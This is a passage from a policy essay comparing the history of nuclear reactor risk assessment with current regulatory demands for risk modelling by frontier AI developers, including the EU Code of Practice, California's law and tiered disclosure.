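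The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A valve stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The official investigators recommended wider use of PRA.

In 1988 the Commission asked every plant operator to search its own plant for weaknesses, and most used a PRA to do so. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA alongside its older safety rules in all regulatory matters where the data and techniques were good enough. By then the main uses of PRA were finding a plant's worst weaknesses and judging proposed changes. The Commission could do both without settling the dispute over the 1975 total.

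### What the models in use had in common

| Model | Decisions it informs | Who keeps it up to date | Outside review | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor PRAs | Changes to plants and rules | Operators, under the regulator | Repeated, much of it public | Routine |
| Bioterrorism assessment | Spending on defences | DHS | One severe public review | Uneven |
| Strategic Command's assessment | Current military posture | Strategic Command | Very little | Weekly |
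| 2013 nuclear fault tree | None in particular | Nobody | Open to anyone | None known |

Each of the three models that officials use has an institution that maintains it and an official who expects its results. The 2013 fault tree has neither, and its false-alarm data end in 1983. A model also seems more likely to be used if it informs a specific decision. A reactor operator can use one to estimate how a new maintenance schedule would change the chance of core damage, but the bioterrorism assessment had the much vaguer purpose of guiding investment.

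Access to secret data matters less than one might expect. DHS had it, and its assessment still drew severe criticism, while reactor analysts mostly needed ordinary records of pumps and valves. Open review does not seem necessary for official use, since Strategic Command's assessment reaches the top of the government with almost no open review. But official use is not evidence of quality. Outsiders cannot judge the command's ratings, whereas critics of the reactor study found faults that analysts could then correct.

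Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and reactors had other advantages. Their components have known failure rates, they do not adapt to safeguards, and the Commission could compel operators to do the work. The 1979 accident also gave the study some support within months of its partial disavowal. Analysts of nuclear war cannot expect similar confirmation.

### What regulators ask of AI developers

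Officials have asked AI developers for risk models before specialists have agreed on how to build them. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for both risk modelling and risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" modelling without defining it, and that specialists do not agree on what the state of the art is. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm to follow the Code, but they can use several formats, including percentages and sums of money or a single word such as "moderate".

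One argument for leaving the method open is that a compulsory method can preserve early mistakes. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required the 1975 study's exact procedure, later studies might have repeated the understated uncertainties that the Lewis group found in 1978. But if every developer chooses its own method, regulators cannot compare the results, and a developer with several defensible methods has a reason to choose the one that gives the most reassuring answer.

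Developers mostly set the thresholds in their safety frameworks in words instead of numbers. Jackson and colleagues think that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with making biological weapons, identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. A rating of "low" has the same weakness. Even if it rests on extensive testing, readers cannot tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million, over what period, or whether another developer means the same thing by it. A developer could keep the word and add the range of probabilities it stands for. This would show where two developers disagree, though it would not make the judgement more accurate.

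California's law on frontier AI is more specific about harm, requiring developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. Jackson and colleagues see this as part of a shift towards measurable thresholds, though the law sets no threshold for probability. Some existing models also don't estimate harm from single events. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, estimates total damage in a year. At about $0.8 million per successful attack, roughly 1,250 attacks would cause $1 billion of damage, but none would come near the law's threshold for a single event.

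AI risk models have a natural use in deciding whether to release an AI system and with what safeguards. The information needed for that decision is scattered, much as it is for nuclear war. Developers know what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, while governments know more about the people who might misuse those systems. A developer or an intelligence agency working alone will therefore have to guess at what the other knows.

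No institution yet has a standing responsibility to maintain such models, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and plant operators do for reactors. Jackson and colleagues recommend creating institutions that can update them, along with independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. Under tiered disclosure, the public might see a model's structure and results, while a regulator also sees the inputs that would help an attacker or a competitor. The National Academies suggested something similar for Strategic Command. Tiered disclosure is easier to arrange for AI, because a regulator can require access to the full model before accepting a developer's estimate.
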